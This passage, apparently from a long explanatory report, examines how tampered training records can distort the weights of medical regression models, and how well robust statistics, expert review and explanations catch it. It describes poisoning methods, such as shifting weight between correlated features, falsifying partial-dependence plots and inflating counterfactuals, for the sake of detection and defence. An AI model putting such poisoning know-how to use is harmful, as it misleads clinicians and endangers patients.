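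This remedy can't detect a changed label on a patient with ordinary features. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust inference with binary data*, found that misclassified outcomes can also distort ordinary logistic estimates and tests. Trimmed likelihood addresses them by discarding the records whose labels are least probable under the model, such as a death with a predicted risk of 1%, and refitting until the set of discarded records stops changing. *Robust Identification of Target Genes and Outliers in Triple-negative Breast Cancer Data* (2018) combines trimming with an elastic-net penalty. It also uses a common final step, which restores every record that the trimmed model does not flag as an outlier and refits the model.

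### The error that no method can avoid

No method removes all of the error. In Study A, where a coder could have changed up to 20 labels, the original weight was between 0 and 0.08. Robust methods cannot narrow this range, because the data consist of only four counts (deaths and survivals with and without the factor) and a false death looks the same as a real one.

The same argument applies to larger models. An attacker who can change a share ε of the labels can make data produced by one set of weights look like data from a slightly different set. For linear regression with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, no method can guarantee an error in the weights smaller than some fixed multiple of σε, however many patients the data include.

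Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, prove that trimmed likelihood comes close to this limit. When an attacker has seen all the data and changed a share ε of the labels, the error for linear regression is of order

σ × ε × log(1/ε)

For logistic regression, the limit on the error is of order ε × log(1/ε). The proof requires extreme feature values to be very rare and ε to be below some small constant. It allows correlated features, but measures the error on a scale that removes the correlation. The limit for a single weight therefore grows by the same factor of 3.2 when two features have a correlation of 0.95.

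Handling false feature values requires a stronger assumption, that the analyst knows the features' true variances and correlations in advance. A hospital could perhaps take these from a national registry, but not from the suspect data. The method first discards records with unusual features. Later work relaxes some of these conditions. In *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, Liu and Novikov develop efficient methods for correlated features. In *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients*, Sasai and Fujisawa (2025) prove sharper limits under weaker assumptions when both the features and the noise contain outliers.

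### Do the constants mean anything for 4,000 patients?

Results like these hold only up to a constant factor, which may decide whether a doctor can trust a weight's sign. Awasthi and colleagues require on the order of d/ε² records, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of labels changed. With ten features and 2% of labels changed, that is 25,000 records if the unstated constant is 1. With 4,000 patients, the condition holds only if ε is at least 5%, and at 5% the error formula gives 0.15σ. If the constant in the error formula is also 1, the sign of a standardised weight of 0.5 is safe. If that constant is 10, the error is 1.5σ, and no weight in a typical medical table is large enough for its sign to be safe.

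*Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (Mukhoty, Dey and Kar, 2022) presents a method that weights each record by how probable its label is under the current model. The method at first treats all labels as roughly equally credible, then becomes stricter as the fit improves. Mukhoty, Dey and Kar prove that it recovers the exact weights of a least-squares model when a fully adaptive adversary, who sees all the data first, has changed up to 0.36% of the labels, or 14 labels in a dataset of 4,000 patients.

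Even the 0.36% limit assumes that honest labels contain no noise, so that they all lie exactly on the model's line or plane and any label off it must have been changed. Medical outcomes always contain some noise. The limit rises to 18% against an adversary who picks the records without seeing the data but sees everything before choosing the false labels. That proof allows noise, but the error is then of order σ × ε^(1/3), or 0.27σ for 2% of labels if the constant is 1. There is no such proof for logistic regression, although the method did well in experiments. The 0.36% is only the level covered by the proof, and the method may tolerate more in practice. In simulations, it still recovered the weights well with up to 40% of labels corrupted.

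Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, appears to tolerate more bad records. It is zero for records on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin, and increases linearly for the rest. Talwar (2020) proves in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* that an attacker can flip a constant share of the labels with almost no effect on accuracy. With many features, the flipped records point in different directions, so their effects largely cancel. If the attacker can also choose the features, the effects can add up, and the share of bad records that the method can tolerate is much smaller.

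This guarantee covers accuracy, not the weights. It also assumes a gap between the two classes. When every record lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, the gap must be of order log(d)/√d, where d is the number of features. With 12 features and a constant of 1, the gap would be 0.72 on each side of the boundary, which is most of the available space. The records of patients who die after surgery overlap heavily with those of patients who survive, so there is no gap. Balcan and Haghtalab explain that without assumptions like these, it can be NP-hard to find a linear classifier noticeably better than guessing, even when a nearly perfect one exists.

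*Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2026) comes closest to what a reader of a table of weights needs. It combines trimmed likelihood with a lasso penalty and proves that the method finds which features have nonzero weights in linear and logistic models, even if an attacker changes both the features and the labels of a constant share of the records. Any locally optimal solution is good enough, so the method doesn't have to search for the best possible group of records. The number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the constant share, which does not shrink as the dataset grows but could be 5% or 0.05%.

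The size of the true weights matters as well. In *A Theoretical Study of the Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, Maurya and Honorio derive a condition that any method must meet to recover the right features, and find that the chance of success depends on the correlations between features and on how much the attacker can change. In *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) study guarantees for each weight when only k of d features matter. About k × log(d) records are enough if the problem is fixed independently of the recorded features, but any method needs at least about k² if an adversary can adapt the problem to those features. With 100 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, that is about 700 records in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so 4,000 patients would be enough only in the first.

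| Result | Bad records it tolerates | What it protects | For 4,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | A small share of labels | Size of the weights | Error of at least 0.15σ with ten features, times a constant |
| Mukhoty and colleagues | 0.36% of labels, chosen after seeing the data | Exact weights | 14 labels, if honest labels contain no noise |
| Talwar | A constant share of labels | Accuracy | Does not apply if the classes overlap |
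| Maurya and colleagues | A constant share of whole records | Which features matter | Depends on the constant |

For a dataset of this size, these theorems are mainly useful for choosing a method. The exact counts of label flips and deletions for a least-squares weight are more informative because they apply to the patients actually in the data and contain no unknown constants.

### Rare patients who are real

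Trimming assumes that records which fit badly are bad records. *Robust Multi-Model Subset Selection* (Cohen Freue, 2023) notes that outliers are not always errors and may contain valuable information. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients take a drug that raises a liver enzyme by 20 standard deviations in one patient in 50 and has no effect on the rest. Least squares gives the drug a statistically significant weight of 0.4. Trimming 2% of the records removes all ten patients the drug harmed, and the weight falls to about zero.

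Rare yes/no outcomes cause the same problem even when no patient is unusual. In Study A, the deaths have the largest residuals because most patients survive. If the analyst trims 20 records, all of them will be deaths among patients without the factor, since the model gives those deaths the lowest probability. The recorded risk in that group then falls from 8% to 4.2%, and the odds ratio rises from 1.57 to 3.14. Trimming 10% of the records would remove every death in the study.

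Methods that discard records with unusual feature values have a similar problem with rare factors. In Study B, 90% of the patients lack the factor, so the three quarters of the records that lie closest together all have a value of 0. The method would then discard all 400 patients with the factor as outliers. Before relying on a robust fit, the analyst should check which patients it left out and how many of them had the outcome or the factor of interest.

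### Comparing the ordinary and robust weights

Some difference between the ordinary and robust fits is expected even when the data are unaltered. If the noise is normally distributed, Huber regression with the usual cut-off is about 95% as efficient as least squares, so its estimate of a weight should fall within about half a standard error of the least-squares estimate 95% of the time. Estimates from methods that discard more data vary more. In Croux and colleagues' simulations without outliers, the ordinary and weighted estimates could differ by almost two standard errors by chance.

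A larger difference is a reason to check the records that the robust method discarded or discounted. If they are false, the analyst can remove them and report an ordinary fit to the rest. If they are genuine, the ordinary weight is an average over all patients, while the robust weight describes the majority, and a doctor choosing a treatment may need both. For a rare yes/no outcome such as death, though, a difference after trimming may mean only that the method removed real deaths.

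If the methods agree on a weight, a few records with conspicuous residuals did not produce it, but less conspicuous tampering could have. For example, Mei and Zhu's first attack on the lake data would shift the slopes from least squares, Huber regression and trimming by the same amount, so the three methods would still agree just as closely, but on a false result.

Agreement between two methods with the same weakness is also poor evidence. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.95, 17 added records moved the weight of 0.5 from the relevant feature to the irrelevant one. Huber regression gives weights of about 0.02 and 0.48, nearly the same as the false least-squares weights. Trimming 17 records doesn't help, because dozens of genuine patients have larger residuals than the false records. A method that checks for unusual combinations of features would discard the 17 records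 and return weights close to 0.5 and 0. The analyst should therefore compare the ordinary fit with at least one method that limits the influence of records with large residuals and one that limits the influence of records with unusual feature combinations. If these fits give a weight opposite signs and nobody can check the records responsible, the analyst can't determine its sign from the data.

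## Whether experts notice that the weights are wrong

A well-known case from the 1990s supports the common claim that an expert would notice a false weight, but experiments on how people use models support it less. If the claim is right, a surgeon who knows what kills patients could catch tampering that deletion audits and robust regression miss.

### The asthma weight

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made up of readable if-then rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment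 there worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, they might have sent patients with asthma home.

The project's logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight. The neural networks, which were the most accurate models, had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read them to find out what else they had learned. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma weight to zero or a positive number.

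The weight stood out because it contradicted established medical knowledge. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the same project. The modellers asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor and concluded that early treatment probably explained the pattern.

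However, the project missed two similar patterns. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, which draws a curve for each feature, to 14,199 of the project's patients. It linked not only asthma to lower risk, but also chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor would hardly expect chronic lung disease to protect someone with pneumonia, so experts can miss even a sign that contradicts medical knowledge.

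Nobody had tampered with the asthma data, and the doctors' explanation was probably right. But if somebody had created the same negative weight by recording dead asthma patients as survivors, the doctors could have given the same explanation, and the researchers might have looked no further. Experts can explain many different patterns. Caruana and colleagues, for example, suggest that the risk of death jumps at about 67 because people have retired, and at 86 because doctors may treat very old patients differently. They add that the second jump could be an artefact, and that another sample of patients would help to settle it.

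### How much a surprising sign reveals

Suppose attackers have reversed the sign of one factor's weight in 2% of tables, and the other tables have the right sign. If an expert sees a negative weight, the chance that attackers reversed it depends on how sure the expert already was that the factor raises the risk.

| Expert's confidence that the factor raises risk | Chance that somebody reversed the negative weight |
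|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

In the bottom row, the probability of a reversed weight on a harmful factor is 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2%, and the probability of an honest weight on a protective factor is 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1%. If an expert has no opinion about the factor, seeing the sign leaves the chance of tampering at 2%. These figures are too high for most real tables, because honest data can also produce a misleading sign, as they did for asthma.

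Knowing the right sign doesn't help an expert catch an attacker who makes a weight larger or smaller without reversing it, or who invents an association the expert expects. In Study A, 60 patients with the factor died, and 40 without it died. The original figures could have been 50 and 50, with an outcome coder changing ten labels in each group. An expert who believed the factor was harmful would see the expected sign and a believable size, and would have no reason to object.

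### Visible weights and an overpriced apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a linear model's weights helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

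The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price, because the model took no account of how few bedrooms there were. In the first two experiments, which had 2,000 participants in all, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who didn't. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had some understanding of how it worked, but this didn't help them correct it.

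In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model. Visible weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people less likely to correct the prediction, but with it the weights made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distract people from the details of the apartment.

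These results have limited relevance to a cardiologist studying a table of risk factors. The participants were not experts, they were judging prices rather than weights, and nobody had tampered with the training data. More encouragingly, the researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price, so people who deliberately look for mistakes in a table can find them.

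They can also see mistakes where there are none. The eight-feature version gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because it is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that some participants may have mistaken this for an error. An expert who judges the sign of each weight separately could make the same mistake with many tables of weights learned from unaltered data.

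### Clinicians shown deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

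Participants judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

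| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the accuracy points lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped quite a lot or made things slightly worse. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the age-based model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the flaw to be obvious and were surprised that participants kept relying on the biased predictions. Accuracy fell mainly because participants diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

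A table of weights might make such a bias easier to see, because the feature would appear in words as "age 80 or over", while a clinician has to interpret a bright patch on a bone. But most doctors would find a positive weight for old age natural in a pneumonia model, so they might accept it anyway. The participants were also answering a web survey with no real patients at risk, so they may have been less careful than in a hospital.

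A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes another study in which explanations added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant further increase. The study tested explanations of a helpful model, so it doesn't replicate the finding about biased models.

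### Explanations built to win trust

An attacker who knows what experts want to see can try to show it to them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

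Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students had wanted left out, and ignored the two features they had wanted used. They also built three explanations, each a simpler set of rules that matched the model on 97% to 99% of cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

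| What the student saw | Race and gender listed | Jail terms and missed court dates listed | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those figures and the other two is too large to dismiss. The students' written reasons also suggest that they based their decisions mainly on whether race and gender were listed.

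The explanations could leave out race and gender because other features carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof uses an extreme case, in which two features always have the same value. If the model uses the feature that readers object to, an explanation can mention only the one they like and still match every prediction the model makes.

A table of linear weights can't mislead in quite this way, because it lists the weights the model uses. But an attacker can get a similar result by adding a few training records that move the weight from one of two correlated features to the other. An attacker who had surveyed the experts first would know which feature they would rather see in the table.

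Six other students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This result is promising, but the group was very small. Questioning a model also shows only what the model does, so it cannot reveal that the model learned from false records.

None of these experiments showed participants a table of weights from poisoned data, so they provide only indirect evidence about that case. But they give good reason to doubt that people will reliably spot a flaw just because it is visible.

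### Why a second explanation is not an independent check

A reader who doubts a weight might ask the analyst to explain the model in another way. A common choice is a partial-dependence plot. To draw one for age, software sets every patient's age to 50, averages the predicted risks, and repeats this for other ages:

PD(z) = average prediction when every patient's age is z

For a linear regression, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the weight for age, so it only repeats information in the table. For a logistic regression, the plot is a curve, but it still rises if the weight is positive and falls if the weight is negative.

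The analyst could try a more flexible model, but then somebody can falsify the plot without changing the model. For example, a model might predict that risk rises by one percentage point per decade of age for patients with high blood pressure and falls by one point for everyone else. If half of the patients have high blood pressure, the plot is flat. If somebody edits the blood pressures so that 80% of patients appear to have high blood pressure, the plot rises by 0.6 points per decade, although the model and every patient's age are unchanged.

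Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, developed software that searches for such edits and tested it on models that predict heart disease. By changing two other features, they could make a support vector machine's prediction appear either to rise or to fall with age. The data as a whole changed little. When the software searched for the largest distortion of the age plot, the average squared change was 2 millionths for a linear model, 451 millionths for the support vector machine and 798 millionths for a decision tree. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't have the original data, and most people reading a published table don't have it either.

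Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change to someone's features that would change the model's decision, such as how much more a rejected applicant must earn to get a loan. In a logistic model, the change needed in a single feature is

required change in the log odds / feature's weight

A counterfactual explanation calculated from a false weight is also false. If a patient's log odds must fall by 0.4 to get below a treatment threshold, and blood pressure has a weight of 0.02 per unit, the explanation is that blood pressure would have to fall by 20 units. If poisoning halves the weight, the required fall becomes 40 units. If poisoning reverses the weight's sign, the explanation becomes that blood pressure would have to rise.

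Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that adding training records can increase how much rejected applicants must change to be accepted. Their method takes people the model would reject, preferably those close to being accepted, and changes their features enough for the model to accept them. It then adds these altered records to the training data, still labelled as rejections. After the model is retrained, real applicants tend to need larger changes to be accepted.

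Artelt and colleagues tested this on credit, crime and diabetes data, using a linear support vector machine, random forests and neural networks. With 10% poisoning, the typical required change grew for all nine combinations of data and model under two of the four methods for finding counterfactuals. Under a third method, this took 20% poisoning. Under the fourth, the attack failed in three of the nine combinations even at 40%. Two standard outlier detectors found a smaller share of the added records than random guessing would have. The models became less accurate as the number of added records grew, so a clean test set might have revealed the larger attacks.

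If a weight, a plot and a counterfactual all depend on the same suspect data, their agreement is poor evidence that the weight is right. Records from an independent source provide a better check. A deletion audit also uses the suspect data, but it can identify a handful of influential records even when the weight seems plausible.

### Writing down the expected signs first

Experts can make better use of what they know by writing down their expectations before they see the table. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend something similar for predictions, based on their third experiment. Their evidence concerns apartment prices, and none of these studies tested the practice with weights. But it takes little effort, and it prevents an expert from seeing a surprising sign and then deciding that it makes sense.

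For each feature, the expert would write down the expected sign, a rough range for the odds ratio, and how sure they are. A heart surgeon might expect previous heart surgery to have an odds ratio between 2 and 4 and be almost certain that it is above 1. The range matters because an attacker can halve Study A's weight with ten label flips without changing its sign. The expert should also know which other features are in the model, since a weight learned from unaltered data may change sign when the analyst adds or removes another feature. The expert must be allowed to answer "no expectation", because otherwise they will guess.

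No one who can alter the records should have access to the list. An attacker who had it could keep the familiar weights as the expert expects them and change only the others, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani used their survey to choose which features to show.

If a weight contradicts what an expert confidently expects, the analyst should check the records and look for a cause other than tampering, such as the intensive care that protected asthma patients. Changing the weight by hand made sense in the pneumonia project, where the goal was a safe way to decide whom to admit. If the table is being read as evidence, changing a weight would only replace the data with the expert's opinion.

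Expert review cannot protect the entries marked "no expectation". These will often include the factor that the researchers set out to study, because a new risk factor is worth studying when nobody knows its effect. An expert can recognise a wrong sign for age or previous surgery, but not for a blood marker that nobody has measured before.

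## What a false weight does to decisions

A false weight that experts fail to notice does harm only when somebody acts on it. Software may use the weights to calculate a dose or a risk score for each patient. Doctors may start or stop treating a factor because of its weight. A committee may write the weight into a rule, such as a payment formula or a treatment guideline. Tampering that ruins one of these uses may hardly affect another.

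### When a model sets the dose

Jagielski and colleagues, who developed TRIM, also measured how their attack could affect patients. They used records from a dataset of 5,700 people taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. Linear models predicted each patient's weekly dose from 167 features, including genetic variants and other medicines. The researchers added false records until these made up 20% of the training data.

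| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (lasso) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and raising that by 139% gives 72 mg. Even when false records made up only 8% of the training data, half of the doses changed by about 75% or more. The attacker did not need to see the hospital's own data, because attacks designed on a separate sample of warfarin patients increased the prediction error at least as much.

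A hospital could find errors this large by comparing the model's doses with those of a few dozen patients whose treatment is going well. Doctors also adjust warfarin doses by testing how fast a patient's blood clots, so they would probably correct many wrong doses, though perhaps not before some patients had bled. The attack aimed to make predictions worse, so the results do not show how far any single weight moved.

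An attack that changes the weights but barely changes the predictions does little harm to decisions based on those predictions. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, giving all the weight to the wrong feature raised the average squared error by only 3%, so a dose calculated from that model would usually be close to the right one. The harm would come if a doctor relied on the table of weights and treated the wrong factor.

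An altered model can make bad decisions even when its average error barely changes. Suppose a hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and someone has altered Study A so that the factor's weight is −0.04. The original model would select the 500 patients with the factor, of whom 60 die. The altered model selects the 500 without it, of whom 40 die. The average squared error differs by less than 2%, yet the hospital monitors the lower-risk half of its patients. It should therefore test the model's decisions on clean records, as well as its average error.

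### A treatment based on discredited trials

Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors hoped that starting them shortly before surgery would prevent heart attacks. Doctors came to trust suspect estimates of the drugs' effects, which then entered the rules. These estimates were treatment effects pooled from clinical trials, not weights from a machine-learning model.

Much of the evidence came from DECREASE, a family of six studies led by Don Poldermans at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. The first, published in 1999, reported a 91% reduction in deaths and heart attacks. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how US organisations then put the treatment on a list of recommended safety practices and made it a measure of hospital quality. Poldermans also chaired the group that wrote the 2009 guideline of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). The guideline gave the treatment the strongest recommendation,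 class I, for patients with ischaemic heart disease having high-risk surgery.

*Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) describes what Erasmus University's investigation found in 2011 and 2012. Only one of the studies had complete patient data. Investigators compared the data with the hospital's medical records and concluded that at least 97% of the patients could not have taken part as described. For DECREASE IV, one of the two trials behind the recommendation, they found no record that anyone had prescribed the drug to any patient, and many of the trial's outcomes were fictional. The university dismissed Poldermans for research misconduct.

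The other trial, DECREASE I, was too old for the first investigation, and a later investigation could not trace its patients. Cole and Francis consider it unreliable too, partly because its tables imply that one patient had minus one heart attacks, but nobody has proved that its data were false.

In 2013, Cole, Francis and colleagues pooled nine randomised trials, leaving out DECREASE. Among patients who started beta-blockers, 162 of 5,264 died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who received a placebo. The treatment raised the risk of death by 27% (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). It reduced non-fatal heart attacks by 27% but increased strokes by 73%. In a separate review, *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), cardiovascular deaths were 83% lower with beta-blockers in the DECREASE trials and 25% higher in the others, although the increase was not statistically significant.

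The evidence that replaced DECREASE is also sensitive to a few records. In the simple totals, changing one patient's outcome removes statistical significance, and changing 33, or 0.3% of the patients, cancels the difference in deaths. Most of the data came from one large trial, POISE, so the result depends heavily on that trial's record-keeping. Cole and Francis praise the trial's investigators for finding fraudulent data and publicly removing it.

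In *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014), the European Society of Cardiology disputed the new conclusion, objecting that POISE had used very high doses immediately before surgery, which its guideline did not recommend. It also cited a registry study that favoured the treatment, at least for non-vascular surgery. Cole and Francis reply that the POISE dose was conventional, given the drug's slow-release form. They also point out that the registry's raw death rate was higher with beta-blockers (1.4% compared with 1.0%), and that the association reverses only after the researchers match similar patients.

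The dispute over doses is a good reason to be unsure about starting a low dose several days early, but it doesn't support a class I recommendation, because without DECREASE there was too little evidence about early treatment to show a benefit. The ESC still kept the recommendation at class I until 31 July 2014, more than two and a half years after the university discredited the trials. It then lowered the recommendation to class IIb, which means that usefulness is less well established.

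Even the new guideline relied on DECREASE indirectly. It referred to a benefit in five studies of high-risk surgery, but Cole and Francis found that four were trials with neutral results and the fifth was DECREASE I. Removing a study from a reference list does not remove its influence if other researchers have already pooled its false estimate with genuine ones.

More recent US advice, in the American Heart Association's *2024 Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Management slide set*, is that doctors should not start beta-blockers on the day of surgery in patients with no immediate need, because this increases deaths. If a patient has a new reason to take them, doctors may start them well before the operation, ideally more than seven days before. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* reports that treatment prevents one heart attack for every 72 patients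 and causes one death for every 214.

### The estimate of 800,000 deaths

In January 2014, Cole and Francis published an article in the *European Heart Journal* estimating how many people might have died because doctors followed the guideline. They multiplied the number of operations in Europe each year by the death rate after surgery and by the share of deaths that the treatment would have caused. With a risk increase of 27%, that share is 0.27/1.27, or about 21%:

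40,000,000 × 0.019 × 0.21 ≈ 160,000 deaths a year

Over five years this comes to 800,000. The journal removed the article after two days. According to Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014), the editor said that the article contained scientific statements and had mistakenly bypassed peer review. Cole and Francis replied that they had only multiplied published numbers and had told readers other estimates were possible.

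The arithmetic is correct, but it treats all 40 million patients as if they had started beta-blockers because of the guideline. A commenter on Retraction Watch objected that the trials had enrolled people at raised risk or having major surgery. If only a tenth of operations fit that description, the estimate falls by 90%. The confidence interval is also wide, running from a 1% increase, which would mean about 7,500 deaths a year in the same formula, to a 60% increase, which would mean 285,000.

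The researchers' narrower estimate, for the UK, was up to 10,000 deaths a year among 2.5 million operations for which the guideline recommended the treatment. But Francis said in an interview, reported by NEJM (2013), that there was no way to reliably assess the true damage. The trials are reasonable evidence that starting beta-blockers just before surgery causes deaths, but they cannot support a particular death toll.

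### Why the same reasoning applies to weights

A treatment effect from a trial is a feature weight, where the feature is whether the patient received the drug. A meta-analysis averages these effects over several trials, so false records in one trial can change the average much as they change a weight in a single dataset. DECREASE I contributed under 1% of the published trial data, yet people kept citing it against the results of all the other trials.

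The trials used random assignment, which prevents confounding, so a genuine result would have been good evidence that the drug caused the difference. Most tables of weights come from data without random assignment. A doctor who wants to treat a factor because of its weight in hospital records has to worry about confounding even if every record is true.

Rules can also give people a reason to alter the next dataset. When Medicare announced that it would pay nursing facilities more for certain diagnoses, the facilities recorded more of them. Anyone who refits the payment formula on those later records will be using data that the formula has influenced.

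### A procedure for deciding

Someone who has a suspect table and a decision to make can proceed as follows:

1. Name the reading that the decision depends on, such as the sign of one weight.
2. Find the smallest number of altered records that would overturn it.
3. Estimate the largest number that somebody could plausibly have altered, and in what way.
4. Compare the cost of acting on a false reading with the cost of ignoring a true one.

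Suppose that in each of Studies A and B, one coder entered the outcomes for 1% of the patients. The coder could choose which patients, and nobody logged which ones they were. The decision depends on whether the factor's weight is positive.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed outcomes that would reverse the sign | 21 | 17 |
| Outcomes the coder could have changed | 10 | 40 |
| Possible range of the original weight | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

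The weight in Study A would stay positive even if any ten changes were undone. The true weight in Study B could be negative, because as few as eight of the 400 patients with the factor might really have died. That would be a risk of 2%, compared with 8% among patients without it.

An analyst cannot rely on the reported statistical significance in either study. If the original weight in Study A was 0.02, its z was only 1.1, so chance could easily explain it. The analyst can rule out that the coder created the positive sign in Study A, but the coder may still have turned a weak result into a significant one.

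A work log could change the conclusion about Study B. If the log showed that the hospital assigned 40 patients to the coder at random, about four of them would have the factor. Even falsifying all 40 outcomes in the most damaging way would then have moved the weight by only about 0.02, which would not change its sign.

The fourth step requires numbers from outside the table. Imagine that a health service is considering a drug for everyone with the factor, and that other research has settled the question of confounding. If the weight is truly positive, the drug will prevent 50 deaths a year. If it isn't, the drug will cause 20 through side effects. Starting the drug is better than doing nothing if the chance that the reading is right exceeds

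20 / (20 + 50) = 29%

If the numbers were reversed, the chance would have to exceed 71%. The count of altered records shows only what the coder could have done, so someone still has to judge the chance that the coder did it.

### Act, check or collect new data

Besides starting the drug now or doing nothing, the health service could spend a week rechecking the records that determine the sign, or a year collecting new data. The table shows the expected number of deaths prevented over five years, assuming that either check gives the right answer and that the service starts the drug only if the check confirms the reading.

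| | 10% chance that the sign is false | 50% chance that the sign is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start the drug now | 215 | 75 |
| Recheck the records first | 224 | 125 |
| Collect new data first | 180 | 100 |

Waiting a year for new data leads to more deaths than acting at once if the doubt is 10%, but fewer if it is 50%. Rechecking is best in both cases because it takes so little time.

Checking the sign of the weight also takes little work. In Study B, the analyst should start with the 48 recorded deaths among patients with the factor. If hospital charts or a death register confirm all of them, the coder could have inflated the weight only by hiding deaths among the 3,600 patients without the factor. Hiding 40 deaths there would raise the weight by 0.011, so the original weight was at least 0.029. Checking 48 of the 4,000 patients is therefore enough to determine the sign. If the coder had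 reversed the sign, an auditor who checked only ten of the 48 would still have a 98% chance of finding at least one false death.

Rechecking works only if the source documents exist and the coder could not alter them. The Erasmus investigators found no source data for one of the DECREASE studies, so they could not examine it. An analyst in that position should treat the weight as unverified and collect new data from people who had no part in the first study. A new study needs about 880 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 12%. Only one patient in ten in Study B has the factor, so finding 880 patients with it could require screening about 8,800 people.

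The health service could also use the model's predictions without treating the factor, for example by watching high-risk patients more closely. This makes sense when a false alarm has only minor consequences and the predictions have passed a test on clean records. It doesn't avoid the problem in Study B, because the predictions there depend entirely on the suspect weight. The model predicts a 12% risk of death for patients with the factor, but their real death rate in the study could have been anywhere from 2% to 22%. Acting on predictions alone is more useful when a model has many overlapping features, because it can then predict well even if some of its weights are wrong.

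### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act covers both data poisoning and explanation, but its main duties on them do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

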